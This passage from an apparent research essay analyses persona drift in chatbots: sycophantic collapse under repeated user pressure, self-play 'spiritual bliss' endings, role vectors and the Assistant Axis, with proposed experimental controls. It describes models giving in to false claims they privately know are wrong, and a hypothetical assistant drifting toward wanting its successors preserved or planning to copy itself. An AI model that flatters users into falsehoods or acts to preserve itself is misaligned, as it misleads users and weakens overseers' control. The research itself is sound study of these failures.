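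The simulated users were told that the purpose was "evoking interesting persona behavior" in the other model, so they weren't neutral. This instruction was the same for all four topic areas, so it can't by itself explain the differences between them. However, a user discussing machine consciousness has more chances to act on it than one fixing a program. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that simulated users may not behave like real ones and recommend repeating the experiment with people.

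### What the latest message predicts

The researchers also looked for the kinds of message that came before the largest departures from the default. They embedded about 15,000 user messages per model and grouped similar ones. Requests for a limited task, a technical explanation, an edit or practical instructions kept the models near the default. The models moved away when users pressed them to reflect on themselves, demanded that they describe their experience, asked for a particular literary voice or disclosed something painful.

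Prompt following easily explains some of this drift. A user who wants to know "what the air tastes like when the tokens run out" is asking for something other than the ordinary Assistant. Prompt following is a poorer explanation when a user describes their hands shaking in a pottery class, because that message doesn't ask for a new character. The model may have been mirroring the user's mood.

Lu and colleagues then tested how well a message predicted the position of the next reply on the scale. If x₁ to xₖ are the numbers in the message's embedding, the prediction is

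predicted position = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₖxₖ.

A program chooses the constant b and the weights w₁ to wₖ to make the errors small, with a penalty for very large weights. This method is called ridge regression. The accuracy of the predictions is

R² = 1 − (sum of squared errors) / (sum of squared distances from the average position).

An R² of 1 means every prediction is correct, and 0 means the predictions are no better than always guessing the average. The percentages given earlier correspond to an R² of 0.53 to 0.77 for the position of the next reply, depending on the model, and 0.10 for the change in position from the previous reply.

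Lu and colleagues conclude that a model's position depends mainly on the latest message, not on its previous position. If each unsettling message had pushed the model a large step further from the default, the message should have predicted the change in position much better. Random variation between replies could still hide small steps.

A larger problem, which Lu and colleagues partly acknowledge, is that messages in the same conversation resemble each other. Suppose replies about coding always score about 9 and replies about philosophy about 3, with small random movements. The topic of a message would then predict the position almost perfectly and the change hardly at all. The regression would give this same result whether every philosophical message produced a 3 by itself or the first one moved the model to 3 and the model then stayed there whatever the user wrote.

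Another of their experiments shows that the same message can have different effects after different opening turns. The researchers combined 275 role prompts with 10 unrelated questions to make 2,750 opening turns, and followed each one with the same 440 harmful requests. The further a model's first reply was from the default, the more often it gave a harmful answer to the next request (correlations of 0.39 to 0.52). But each opening included an instruction to play a role, which stayed in the context, so the model may simply have kept following it.

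### Users who expect agreement

In another case study, a user insisted that Qwen was "not just pattern matching" and mentioned that their family was worried about them. Qwen was cautious at first but later called the user "a pioneer of the new kind of mind". Lu and colleagues attribute this to sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Sycophancy is a form of mirroring, and several groups have measured it in long conversations.

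*SPINE* (Tang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) gave models 100 questions that assumed something false and 100 requests for advice that assumed a stereotype. Claude Sonnet 5 played a user who was sure of the mistaken belief and answered each reply with a new one-sentence challenge, for up to 25 turns. The researchers counted a collapse when the assistant stated the mistaken belief as a general truth in its own voice. The table shows the percentage of conversations about false claims that had collapsed by each turn.

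| Model | Turn 5 | Turn 10 | Turn 15 | Turn 20 | Turn 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51% | 93% | 96% | 97% | 97% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 50% | 76% | 85% | 90% | 92% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 42% | 62% | 70% | 72% | 74% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25% | 45% | 53% | 58% | 65% |

These figures include the 2 to 8% of conversations in which the model's first reply didn't give the correct answer. The models resisted stereotypes better, and 20 to 62% of the stereotype conversations collapsed by turn 25. Claude Sonnet 5 also judged the replies, including its own, but a person who checked 100 of its verdicts agreed with 88.

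*TRUTH DECAY* (2025), an earlier study of sycophancy, suggests that each biased message may lead a model to revise its position slightly and that these revisions compound, which could explain such a rise. The percentages in the table can't establish this, because they count every collapse so far and can never fall. A better measure is the risk of collapse among conversations that haven't yet collapsed. After turn 5, GPT-5.6 Terra was still holding its position in 75 conversations, and 20 of these (27%) collapsed in the next five turns. After turn 20, it was still holding its position in 42, and only 7 of these (17%) collapsed in the last five turns.

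The risk of giving in to a challenge also fell over the same period for DeepSeek and Claude. Gemini fits the compounding explanation better, since its risk per challenge rose from about 15% in turns 2 to 5 to about 32% in turns 6 to 10. A falling risk doesn't rule out compounding, because the questions on which a model gives in most easily drop out first, leaving those on which it is firmest.

Tang and colleagues also tested a small model, Olmo3-7b-Instruct, that could see only the last ten turns. Its collapse rate on false claims still rose from 70% at turn 10 to 90% at turn 25, so further collapses didn't require a steadily growing context.

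The models also usually still had the correct answer when they collapsed. In models that write out their reasoning before replying, the correct position appeared in the reasoning in 50 to 89% of collapses, depending on the model and the type of question. In one conversation, a user insisted that traffic lights detect cars by their weight. DeepSeek wrote in its reasoning that agreeing would be a lie and that it would add a correction, but its reply didn't include one. This is evidence that the models were mirroring the user rather than degrading, but it doesn't show that they had taken on a new character, because an assistant can give in on a factual question and otherwise remain the same.

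Sycophancy rates vary widely between studies. In medical conversations, *Why LLMs Give In* (2026) reports sycophantic replies in 6.99% of multi-turn trials and 2.53% of single-turn ones. The multi-turn rate was below 1% for GPT-OSS-120B and 14.12% for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-70B.

A model's opinions can also change when nobody is arguing with it. In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (2025), researchers asked models about moral dilemmas, safety and politics, gave them various tasks, and then measured their beliefs and behaviour again. Both changed, though behaviour was more stable than stated beliefs. Comparing before and after can't show which part of the intervening text caused the changes, so researchers also need to compare several kinds of context.

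Jain and colleagues varied what a model saw before it gave advice on ten everyday conflicts from a Reddit forum. In each conflict, forum members had judged the person asking for advice to be in the wrong. The model's advice counted as sycophantic if it didn't suggest that the person had done anything wrong. With no earlier conversation, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave such advice 30% of the time. This rose by an estimated 9 percentage points after synthetic conversations unrelated to the study participant, 12 after the participant's own conversations and 45 after a short profile based on those conversations.

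The increases of 9 and 12 points are close, so most of the effect of participants' own conversations may have had little to do with the participants. The profile came with an instruction to personalise the reply, so following that instruction could explain some of the largest increase. GPT-5.1 showed no significant change with either the conversations or the profile.

Llama 4 Scout wrote nonsense after 55% of the synthetic contexts and 38% of participants' own contexts. Jain and colleagues excluded those contexts, which kept the nonsense out of the sycophancy figures but meant the remaining contexts weren't a random sample.

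### Controls for the user's influence

In the running example, the assistant comes to want its successors to survive. To test for mirroring, researchers could write three user scripts that raise the same subjects equally often and differ only in the user's attitude. The table gives invented examples.

| Script | Example message | Prediction if the assistant mirrors the user | Prediction if it drifts toward a self-preserving machine |
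|---|---|---|---|
| Leading | "They may delete your successors next year. You must want to stop that." | It wants them to survive | It wants them to survive |
| Neutral | "They may delete your successors next year. When should I export my files?" | It expresses no wish | It wants them to survive |
| Opposing | "They may delete your successors next year. That's no loss to anyone." | It agrees that nothing is lost | It wants them to survive |

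If the wish appears about equally often with all three scripts, the assistant probably isn't copying the user's attitude. It could still be responding to the subject, so researchers also need the neutral conversation about tomatoes described earlier. If the wish appears only when the user mentions successors, prompt following remains a good explanation. A wish that appears with every script could come from an archetype, from post-training or from the default Assistant.

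The opposing script needs particular care because a dismissive user may set up a familiar film scene. People in films often dismiss a machine's feelings just before it turns on them. If the assistant resists only this user, it may be continuing the story that the user's messages began.

The scripts should also match in emotional tone. In *SPINE*, the assistant's position weakened after 44.3% of emotional appeals but only 21.6% of plain disagreements. The simulated user chose when to use each, so the appeals may not have caused the whole difference. Still, if only the leading user is upset, researchers can't tell whether the attitude or the emotion produced the result. They could avoid this by writing calm and upset versions of each script.

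The next step is to send identical user messages to every model. A simulated user who responds freely might treat two assistants differently, which could explain why their characters differ. Replaying messages from an earlier conversation works badly when one refers to something the new assistant hasn't said, but it can work well enough. Lu and colleagues replayed the messages from their case studies while limiting how far the model could move from its default, and found that the conversations still flowed reasonably well.

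Another drawback of replay is that the user can't respond to what the assistant writes. When Tang and colleagues challenged DeepSeek V4 Pro with fixed messages, 20% of the conversations about false claims collapsed by turn 5. When Claude wrote the challenges live using the same four strategies, 33% did. When Claude could choose from 24 tactics, 50% did. An assistant that stays in character during a replay might therefore still drift with a persistent user.

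Even with identical user messages, the assistants write different replies and then build on them. Researchers can test the effect of these earlier replies by replacing them with plain, unemotional ones while keeping the user's messages the same. If the wish at turn 20 disappears, the original replies were helping to sustain it.

The quick check described earlier, sending the turn-20 message in a fresh conversation, removes the whole history. If the assistant expresses the wish in 50% of full conversations and 30% of fresh ones, the earlier turns add 20 percentage points, and the latest message and the system prompt are enough to produce the other 30. This control could also resolve the uncertainty in Lu and colleagues' regression, because if a philosophical message moves a fresh model just as far from the default, the earlier turns weren't needed.

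Some messages don't make sense without the earlier conversation. "Do you still feel that way?" would have to be rewritten as "Do you want your successors to survive?", which introduces the wish the researchers are looking for, so they should use a turn-20 message that stands on its own. Even then, a fresh conversation can't rule out an archetype, since one message may be enough to bring out a character from fiction.

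Researchers can also keep the final question the same and change what comes before it, as *ContextEcho* does. Before each question, a message told the model to set its coding task aside. The shift described earlier still appeared in the answers, so it lasted beyond the task for at least one reply. For nearly all the models, answers to purely factual questions hardly changed.

Returning to a neutral topic for longer shows whether a change persists. In one case study, Lu and colleagues told Qwen to play an information broker who helped with insider trading. Qwen moved further from its default when the user asked about the broker's background, and back toward it when the user asked for practical explanations. After enough explanations, it returned to the Assistant's normal range. It then refused a request about obtaining a fake passport in half of the repeated runs, although it had consistently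 answered earlier unethical requests.

In the running example, the user could ask for help with a spreadsheet for five turns and then mention successors again. If the assistant does the spreadsheet work well, general degradation is unlikely. If the wish returns as soon as the user mentions successors, the assistant may be following the prompt, or the subject may be bringing back an archetype. If the wish appears more often after the break than in the fresh-conversation control, the earlier discussion is still having an effect.

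The remaining control changes the system prompt. Removing it shows how the default Assistant behaves, but reversing it is a stronger test of whether the model is returning to that default. The reversed prompt would describe an assistant that cares about later versions of the model and wants them to survive. If the default Assistant is indifferent to its successors, a model returning to default should express this wish less as the conversation goes on, while a model moving toward a self-preserving machine should keep expressing it or express it more strongly. If the default Assistant already cares about its successors, this test can't separate the two explanations.

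### Estimating the user's share

With the scripts in place, researchers can estimate how much of the drift comes from the user's attitude. In an invented experiment, coders count archetype codes, such as self-preservation and hidden goals, at the start and end of many conversations. With a leading user, the count rises from 2 to 18 per 100 turns. With a neutral user, it rises from 2 to 8. The effect of the leading user is

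(18 − 2) − (8 − 2) = 16 − 6 = 10.

The researchers would attribute 10 codes per 100 turns to the user's framing. The other 6 could come from an archetype, a return to default, post-training or the subject of the conversation.

Those 6 codes are weaker evidence if the experiment was small. If the codes occurred independently, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 0 to 12 with 100 turns coded at each stage, and from about 4 to 8 with 1,000. Real intervals would be wider, because one conversation about escape can produce many codes.

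The subtraction assumes that the user's framing and the archetype have separate, additive effects. That assumption fails if the framing triggers the archetype. For example, a leading user might say only that the assistant must be lonely. This could trigger the trapped machine of science fiction, and the assistant might then describe a secret plan to copy itself. In the subtraction, that plan would count as an effect of the user's framing, even though the user never suggested anything like it.

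Coding new content separately reduces this problem. Suppose 7 of the 10 extra codes repeat the user's ideas and 3 are new. Mirroring explains the 7 well. The assistant produced the other 3 only because of the leading user, but it must have taken their content from somewhere else.

The error can also go the other way. A leading user who treats the assistant as an angel might draw it away from the self-preserving machine it would have played with a neutral user. The count could then rise by 6 with the neutral user and by only 2 with the leading one. Subtracting would give the framing an effect of −4, which combines an increase in angelic content with a decrease in self-preservation. Researchers should therefore report each code separately as well as the total.

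A further comparison can test whether the framing works by bringing out an AI character. The researchers would repeat both scripts with the assistant playing a human, such as a temporary worker who will be replaced in the morning, and change the wording only where it has to fit a human. Suppose the codes for this worker rise by 8 per 100 turns with a leading user and by 5 with a neutral one. The framing effect is then 3, compared with 10 when the speaker is an AI:

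10 − 3 = 7.

About 7 of the 10 codes would then depend on the speaker being an AI. Those 7 could come from fictional machines or from how post-training taught the model to talk about itself.

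## Models talking to models

Researchers can remove the user's framing by having models talk to each other. In self-play, two copies of the same model talk, and each receives the other's replies as if a user had written them. In mixed-play, two different models talk. No human takes part in the conversation, so any mention of shutdown or a hidden self must come from the models or from the researchers' opening prompt.

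Self-play doesn't remove mirroring, because each copy can mirror the other. The copies also have the same habits, so they tend to push the conversation in the same direction. As an invented example, suppose a model answers every warm message with one that is 10% warmer. After 30 messages between two copies, the warmth has grown by a factor of

1.1³⁰ ≈ 17.4.

If a human wrote every second message and matched the model's tone, only 15 messages would add warmth, and the factor would be 1.1¹⁵ ≈ 4.2. A human who found the tone embarrassing would stop the growth. A habit barely visible in ordinary use can therefore dominate a conversation between two copies. The arithmetic is the same whether the habit came from fiction or from post-training.

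### Spiritual bliss

The best-known case comes from the system card (a developer's report on how it tested a model) that Anthropic published for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. The company had two copies of Claude talk to each other, with prompts such as "You have complete freedom". In 90 to 100% of the conversations, the copies soon began to discuss consciousness or their own existence. Across 200 conversations of 30 turns, the word "consciousness" appeared in every transcript, about 96 times on average.

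The copies then turned to profuse thanks and spiritual or poetic language. By turn 30, most conversations were about cosmic unity or collective consciousness, and they often included Sanskrit words, emoji or blank messages. One conversation contained 2,725 spiral emoji. Anthropic called the pattern the "spiritual bliss" attractor state and wrote that it emerged without intentional training. In mathematics, an attractor is a state or set of states that a system approaches from many starting points.

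The usual explanation is amplification. Astral Codex Ten's *The Claude Bliss Attractor* (2025) starts with a simpler case, in which AI images tend to turn into racial caricatures when each is copied from the last. In Ko and Geiping's summary of the explanation, each copy of the model returns a slightly stronger version of its partner's positive tendencies. This accounts for the intensity of the conversations but not their subject, since two copies could just as well have amplified some other interest. The subject may come from the set-up, because being an AI is an obvious topic for two AI models with no task and no other conversation partner.

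Claude also reached this state in automated tests that gave it a specific task or role, sometimes a harmful one, instead of an open prompt. This happened within 50 turns in about 13% of conversations. In one, Claude began by planning a criminal network on the dark web and ended with lines such as "The gateless gate stands open." Convergence from such a different start is more impressive than convergence among conversations that all began with an invitation to talk freely, though it is still convergence within one model.

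Anthropic also ran conversations that the copies could end at any time. The copies ended them after about seven turns. By then they had discussed consciousness and thanked each other, but they had not reached the emoji or the silence. The most extreme stages thus appeared when the copies had no way to stop. Ending their own conversations so readily also makes the copies a poor match for HAL 9000.

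Talk of a shared consciousness would count under the codebook's awakening and collective identity codes, but it fits their human counterparts just as well. "Consciousness recognizes consciousness", a line from one of the transcripts, could come from two people at a meditation retreat. Lu and colleagues' steered models also became mystical when they left the default, so the bliss could be another departure from the Assistant that doesn't lead toward an AI character.

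In April 2026, Anthropic published a similar comparison in its system card for Claude Mythos Preview, with 200 conversations for each of several Claude models. The bliss ending appeared in 32% of Claude Opus 4.1's conversations and disappeared from the 4.5 generation onward. Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 most often ended by exchanging single emoji (57% and 66% of conversations). In 55% of its conversations, Mythos Preview stayed coherent but kept returning to the question of why the conversation wouldn't end.

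Consciousness also became a much less common subject. It was the main topic in 72% of Claude Sonnet 4's conversations but in fewer than 5% of those by Opus 4.6 or Mythos Preview. Stories about conscious machines were still available over this period, and if anything the web gained articles about blissful Claudes. Those articles should have made blissful endings more common if pretraining text alone determined how conversations ended. A change in post-training is the likelier cause, though Anthropic may also have changed the later models' pretraining data. The company says it is unclear whether these differences are personalities or only trained habits of style.

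### Other models, and one model at several stages

An informal catalogue from February 2026 covered models from several companies. The researcher gave each model the same short system prompt, "You are a helpful assistant", and ran 30-turn conversations from five open prompts.

When copies of GPT-5.2 talked to each other, they built procedures. In one conversation, they drafted a "Growth Contract", revised it version by version and asked each other about a job that neither had. When the researcher asked for a conversation about climbing, they began on that topic, moved on to scripts for settling arguments about how gyms grade their routes, and ended up repeating two short lines to each other. Other models began with AI consciousness, turned to increasingly grand metaphors and ended with long farewells. In one case, the messages shrank from paragraphs to words and then to punctuation.

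The researcher also wrote a system prompt that told GPT-5.2 not to design protocols, number its versions or make decision trees. The conversation began normally, but by turn 22 the copies had built a branching procedure for choosing a ten-minute task. Prompt following poorly explains a habit that returned despite an explicit instruction against it, although that instruction did introduce the idea of decision trees.

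Some of the catalogue's details are uncertain. A commenter, wyatt_walls, noticed that the copies of Claude Opus 4.5 seemed to address each other as AIs from the start, although the stated system prompt doesn't mention that they are both AIs. The commenter suspected that the researcher had used a different prompt. That would matter because telling a model that its partner is an AI makes a conversation about AI more likely.

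The most useful comparison in the catalogue involves OLMo, an open model whose developers released checkpoints (versions saved at different points in training). Checkpoints from the same run share the same pretraining, so differences in how their conversations end must come from post-training or chance.

The first stage of OLMo's post-training used example conversations. After 1,000 steps, the copies repeated a list of an assistant's duties, followed by a growing chain of postscripts. After 6,000 steps, all five conversations became loops of identical messages. The next stage, which used preferences between pairs of replies, produced more variety, including programming tutorials and a fantasy story. Early checkpoints from the last stage, reinforcement learning, discussed physics and gene editing, but by step 2,300 four of the five conversations had become hushed exchanges such as "I listen.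 I wait. I am." The finished model's conversations were mixed again, and the researcher found no single pattern typical of OLMo.

With only five conversations per checkpoint, four out of five is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 28% to 99%, so the hushed endings may not have been much more common at step 2,300 than in the finished model. The identical loops are degradation, but anyone who measured only whether the endings were stable would have rated the checkpoint with those loops highest.

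### Where debates end

Open prompts give models no task, and that alone may produce strange endings. But Ko and Geiping's debates had set topics, such as school uniforms, zoos and the death penalty, and each model's debates still ended in their own region, including in the neutral-role and repeated runs.

The regions are broad, though. The separation scores ranged from 1.50 for Nemotron, which leaves a lot of overlap, to 4.08 for Gemini Flash. The published variances imply that a typical Nemotron ending was about 0.61 from the centre of Nemotron's own endings and about 0.70 from the centre of Gemini Flash's.

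These variances also give an estimate of the convergence measure introduced earlier, which compares the distances between endings with the distances between beginnings. It is about 0.22 for Gemini Flash and 0.20 for GPT-4o mini. It is negative for five of the eight models, including Claude Haiku at −0.22, so their debates on different topics ended further apart than they began. The beginnings are a little doubtful because six models had exactly the same spread at turn 1, which was probably the shared opening message rather than a reply.

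According to a judge model's labels, average agreement rose from 0.279 in the first few turns to 0.688 in the last few, on a scale from −1 to 1, although most of the debates had assigned the speakers opposite sides. The speakers may have been mirroring each other, or the agreeable default Assistant may have been showing through the assigned role. By the end, GPT-4o mini was mostly exchanging compliments, while Nemotron repeated slogans.

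Some of these endings were also repetitive. Ko and Geiping measured how much the wording of consecutive turns overlapped, on a scale from 0 to 1. The overlap settled between about 0.67 and 0.85 for the GPT, Gemini and Nemotron models but reached only about 0.2 for Grok and Claude. A compression ratio would probably separate the same two groups. For the repetitive models, a stable region may partly reflect text that had stopped changing.

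### How far one model pulls another

Mixed-play can test whether a model keeps its own ending with a different partner. Ko and Geiping used two measures, both based on embeddings of the last replies. Let s_A be model A's ending in self-play, s_B model B's ending in self-play, and m model A's ending after a debate with B, all on the same topic. Partnerward pull is

α = (m − s_A) · (s_B − s_A) / |s_B − s_A|²,

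where the dot means multiplying matching numbers and adding the results. A pull of 0 means that A made no progress toward B's usual ending, and 1 means that it went the whole way. A negative pull means that it moved away.

Off-axis drift is how far A moved in other directions, as a fraction of the distance between the two self-play endings:

δ = |(m − s_A) − α(s_B − s_A)| / |s_B − s_A|.

As an invented example with two numbers instead of 384, let s_A = (0, 0), s_B = (4, 0) and m = (1, 3). Then

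α = (1 × 4 + 3 × 0) / 16 = 0.25 and δ = 3 / 4 = 0.75.

Model A has moved a quarter of the way toward B but three times as far sideways. This is close to Claude Haiku's averages, a pull of 0.266 (the 27% mentioned earlier) and a drift of 0.734. GPT-4.1 nano had the largest pull, 0.665, with a drift of 0.788, but it debated only one other model, GPT-4o mini. Average drift was around 0.8 for all seven models.

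Random variation in s_A can look like influence, because the formula for pull uses s_A twice, as the point from which A moved and as the start of the line toward B. A pull of 0.665 therefore does not necessarily mean that A was two-thirds converted to B.

Suppose B always ends at (2, 0), while A ends at (0, 1) half the time and at (0, −1) the other half, whoever its partner is. If A's self-play ending happens to be (0, 1), the line from there to B slopes downward. If A then ends its debate with B at (0, −1), it has moved down, and the formula counts part of that as progress:

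α = (0 × 2 + (−2) × (−1)) / 5 = 0.4.

The same happens if the two endings are reversed. If A ends at the same point both times, the pull is 0. Over many debates, the average pull is 0.2, even though B has no influence. The variation in this example is at right angles to the direction of B. This is realistic, because nearly all random variation among hundreds of numbers is at right angles to any given line.

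The effect can be larger than this. If the two models are really the same, the three endings are independent draws from one distribution. Swapping s_A and s_B turns a pull of α into 1 − α, so the average pull must be 0.5. With hundreds of coordinates, three independent points usually form a roughly equilateral triangle, which gives a drift of about 0.87. The reported averages, 0.27 to 0.67 for pull and 0.73 to 0.89 for drift, are not far from what three unrelated endings would produce.

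Ko and Geiping recognised part of this problem. As a baseline for drift, they swapped the ending A reached with B for one A reached in self-play on another topic, which B couldn't have influenced. Average drift was 0.752 for the substitutes and 0.817 for the real endings, so most of the measured drift would have appeared without B. They gave no such baseline for pull.

A rough one follows from the same figures. Since a substitute is just another self-play ending by A, it should be about as far from s_B as s_A is. If that distance is 1, and the substitute has pull α₀ and drift δ₀, then

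(1 − α₀)² + δ₀² ≈ 1, so α₀ ≈ 1 − √(1 − δ₀²).

| Model | Measured pull | Drift of substitutes | Estimated pull of substitutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano | 0.665 | 0.950 | 0.69 |
| Nemotron | 0.588 | 0.866 | 0.50 |
| Gemini Flash | 0.540 | 0.679 | 0.27 |
| Grok 4.1 | 0.517 | 0.876 | 0.52 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.442 | 0.650 | 0.24 |
| Qwen 3.5 | 0.357 | 0.667 | 0.25 |
| Claude Haiku | 0.266 | 0.748 | 0.34 |

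GPT-4.1 nano's record pull is no larger than its estimated baseline, and neither is Grok's. Gemini Flash and GPT-4o mini moved well beyond theirs, so their partners seem to have influenced them most. The baselines are probably too high, because the endings of debates on different topics should vary more than the endings of repeated debates on the same topic. That would also explain why Claude Haiku fell below its baseline. A better control would repeat each self-play debate on the same topic and calculate the pull of the second ending. Ko and Geiping already have repeated runs for some of the models.

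Their measure of contraction avoids the problem of the shared starting point. It compares the distance between the two models' endings in mixed-play with the distance between their self-play endings. Mixed-play endings were 23.6% closer on average and 68.0% closer for GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 nano, so the two probably did influence each other. But the two mixed-play endings come from the same conversation, while the two self-play endings come from separate ones. Speakers in the same conversation tend to end up on the same subtopic, which can bring their endings closer even if neither changes character. Comparing one model's mixed-play ending with the other's from a different debate between the same two models would remove this effect.

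The labelled traits are better evidence of influence, and they show models mirroring each other with no human involved. When other models debated Claude Haiku, comments on the conversation itself took up about 15 percentage points more of their argument than in self-play. In a debate about banning phones, Claude Haiku asked whether the speakers had tested their agreement or were just reinforcing it. Gemini Flash Lite praised this as "a critical metacognitive insight" and soon adopted the same manner. Gemini Flash Lite, GPT-4o mini and Qwen instead made their partners more flattering.

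### What the different endings imply

Models from different companies have probably trained on much the same novels, film scripts and web pages. If every drifting assistant moved toward one AI archetype, their conversations should end near the same character. Instead, GPT-5.2 wrote procedures, GPT-4o mini exchanged compliments, and the endings of Claude models' conversations differed from one generation to the next. Claude Haiku 4.5 talked about the conversation itself in Ko and Geiping's debates and in Anthropic's open-ended runs, where it was the main subject of 50% of runs. The two groups used very different set-ups, so this habit is unlikely to be a product of either prompt.

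These differences are evidence against a single shared archetype. They fit both the idea that post-training created each habit and the persona selection model, since post-training may have favoured a different character in each model. For example, GPT-5.2's tendency towards procedures could belong to an over-keen engineer from the training text or be a side effect of rewarding well-structured answers. Conversations with finished models can't show which explanation is right. The OLMo runs come closer to doing so, and researchers could extend them to the base model or make controlled changes to the training data.

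The hushed, reverent endings are the best sign of something shared, since both Claude Opus 4 and late OLMo checkpoints produced them. But the models were also in the same situation. Two polite assistants were saying goodbye, neither could leave, and each had to answer the other's farewell, so it isn't surprising that the messages became short and solemn. A small change in the situation replaced the mystical ending when the catalogue's researcher had one copy of Grok play a user who needed spreadsheet help. That conversation went from pivot tables to fantasy football, craft beer and video-game bosses.

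Even if an ending survived such changes, that wouldn't be enough to show that it was an AI archetype. Ko and Geiping compared each model's endings with those of other models, not with a known AI character such as HAL 9000. To test for an archetype, researchers could give two copies the system prompt from the running example and have blind coders label the last few turns. They would then repeat the conversations with both copies playing the temporary worker from the earlier human comparison. If the assistants write about secretly preserving their successors and the workers show no similar concern for their replacements, the ending depends on the speakers being AIs. If the assistants and the workers both end by wishing each other peace, the ending probably doesn't depend on that.

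## Comparing internal representations with those of known characters

Researchers can't always tell from a transcript whether a model is playing HAL 9000 or a human prisoner, but the model's activations, the numbers it computes as it writes, may differ between the two roles. Researchers can read them only if they can run the model themselves, so outsiders can study only the models that developers have released for download.

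### From activations to role vectors

A language model processes text in a series of layers. After each layer, every token has its own list of numbers, called activations. In Llama 3.1 8B, a fairly small model, each list contains 4,096 numbers. Just as two numbers give a position on a map, these give a position in a space with 4,096 dimensions. If a model's activations usually fall in one region when it plays a pirate and in another when it plays a judge, a researcher can use the activations to tell the two characters apart.

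Lu and colleagues mapped these regions for 275 roles, including a gamer, an oracle and a hive. They used another model to help write five system prompts for each role, then had the model under study answer the same 240 questions under each prompt, giving 1,200 responses per role. A judge model labelled how fully each response took on the role, and the researchers kept only roles with at least ten usable responses.

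To get a role vector, they then averaged the activations at a middle layer over all the tokens in a role's usable responses. A single reply's activations depend heavily on its question and wording, but these details largely cancel out over hundreds of replies. They computed separate vectors for fully and somewhat role-played responses, so each model had between 377 and 463 role vectors.

The researchers used principal component analysis to find the main differences between the vectors. This method finds the direction in which a set of points varies most, then the direction at right angles to it that captures the most remaining variation, and so on. For points spread over the surface of a fish, the first component would run from head to tail and the second from back to belly. It took four components to capture 70% of the variation between role vectors in Gemma 2 27B, eight in Qwen 3 32B and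 19 in Llama 3.3 70B.

In all three models, the first component had roles such as evaluator and consultant at one end and fantastical or theatrical roles such as bard and ghost at the other. The default Assistant was almost at the consultant end of this component, but nearer the middle of the others. In Qwen and Llama, the second component ran from collective beings, such as a hive or swarm, to individuals, such as a teenager.

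Lu and colleagues then defined the Assistant Axis directly:

Assistant Axis = (average activation of the default Assistant) − (average of the fully role-playing vectors).

The direction computed with the formula had a cosine above 0.71 with the first component at the middle layer of each model. The researchers recommend using the formula because the first component may represent something else in another model. In Llama 3.1 70B, for instance, the first component didn't clearly separate Assistant-like roles from the rest.

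The axis is reproducible, at least in Qwen. Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026), in *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, rebuilt it from only 30 roles and 50 questions. Their version had a cosine similarity of 0.964 with the published axis, about as close as two of their own runs were to each other (0.969).

On 18,777 ordinary chatbot replies, the persona components explained only 19.4 to 33.6% of the variation in activations, depending on the model. Lu and colleagues think the rest likely includes the content and grammar of the replies. Directly comparing activations at turn 2 and turn 20 of a conversation may therefore mostly measure a change of subject.

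If a character is an archetype from pretraining, the base model should represent it too. Lu and colleagues ran Gemma's base model over text that the post-trained model had written while playing different roles. The first three components were very similar in the two models, with cosines of 0.93, 0.87 and 0.83, which suggests that pretraining had already produced the main distinctions between characters. However, the base model was only reading the post-trained model's text, and distinguishing a bard's writing from a consultant's doesn't show that a model would turn into a bard during a conversation.

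Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* by having base models write the text themselves. For example, a model continued a description of a character called Alex who intended to cause harm. In OLMo-3 7B, the researchers could extract directions for some traits after only 0.22% of pretraining, and these directions still influenced the post-trained model. But the four traits they studied (evil, sycophancy, rudeness and humour) could belong to a human as easily as to an AI.

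### Distance without a destination

A model's distance from the Assistant along the axis doesn't show which character it is moving toward. Two characters, such as the angel and the demon, can be equally far along the axis and still behave differently.

The correlations of 0.39 to 0.52 reported earlier, between a model's position on the axis and its rate of harmful answers, support the same point. Squaring them shows that a straight-line relationship explains only 15 to 27% of the variation in that rate. The rest must come from other things, including chance and the particular role.

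The axis may also be poorly suited to AI characters. Lu and colleagues built it only from responses labeled as fully role-playing, and HAL's responses would often not get that label because he mentions that he is a computer. The default Assistant is also an AI, so HAL might be closer to it than a poet is, and an assistant turning into HAL could then move less along the axis than one writing a sonnet.

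Part of the Assistant Axis may measure storytelling in general. *Many Are My Names* (2026) examined a group of internal features that were almost inactive when a model wrote as the Assistant. Most of them were active in role-play and much more active in stories. The paper suggests that a model may distinguish the Assistant from a role partly through the same mechanism it uses to distinguish the Assistant from a story. The paper therefore uses a direction like the Assistant Axis only as a measuring scale, without claiming it is the one true direction of the Assistant.

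### Why raw similarity misleads

The cosine between the drift and a suspected character's vector can be large enough to suggest a match even when the drift has nothing to do with that character.

Suppose activations contained only two numbers and the default Assistant was at (0, 0). The first coordinate is the Assistant Axis, with negative values further from the Assistant. A rogue AI is at (−3, 2) and a poet at (−3, −2). After 20 turns, an assistant has moved to (−2, 0.1). Its cosine with the rogue AI is

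((−2)(−3) + (0.1)(2)) / (√4.01 × √13) = 6.2 / 7.22 ≈ 0.86.

The cosine with the poet is also high, at 5.8 / 7.22 ≈ 0.80, so a researcher who tested only the rogue AI might wrongly report a strong match. Both cosines are high because both characters and the drifted model are far from the Assistant. Once the researcher removes the first coordinate, the drifted model's movement toward the rogue AI is only 0.1, which is 5% of the rogue AI's own distance in that direction.

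Taking the cosine again after removing the shared axis would make the comparison more misleading. Cosine ignores length, so the leftover 0.1 has a cosine of exactly 1 with what remains of the rogue AI and −1 with what remains of the poet, and a movement that might be chance would look like a perfect match. The direction of the remaining movement is informative only if its length exceeds the variation between repeated runs.

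Real role vectors also share a large component. In *What Roles Do System Prompts Really Assign?*, Sampedro Mazon, Yoon and Saad (2026) built vectors for six occupational roles in Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. For each question, they subtracted the model's default activations from its activations in the role. The component of each vector along the average of all six accounted for 36 to 76% of the vector's squared length in Qwen and 65 to 84% in Llama.

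In Llama, the vectors for a mergers lawyer and a law professor were 37.1° apart, a cosine of about 0.80. With the shared direction removed, they were 75.5° apart, a cosine of about 0.25. The researchers suggest that the shared direction reflects a general shift from adopting any role, but they haven't tested whether it is the same as the Assistant Axis.

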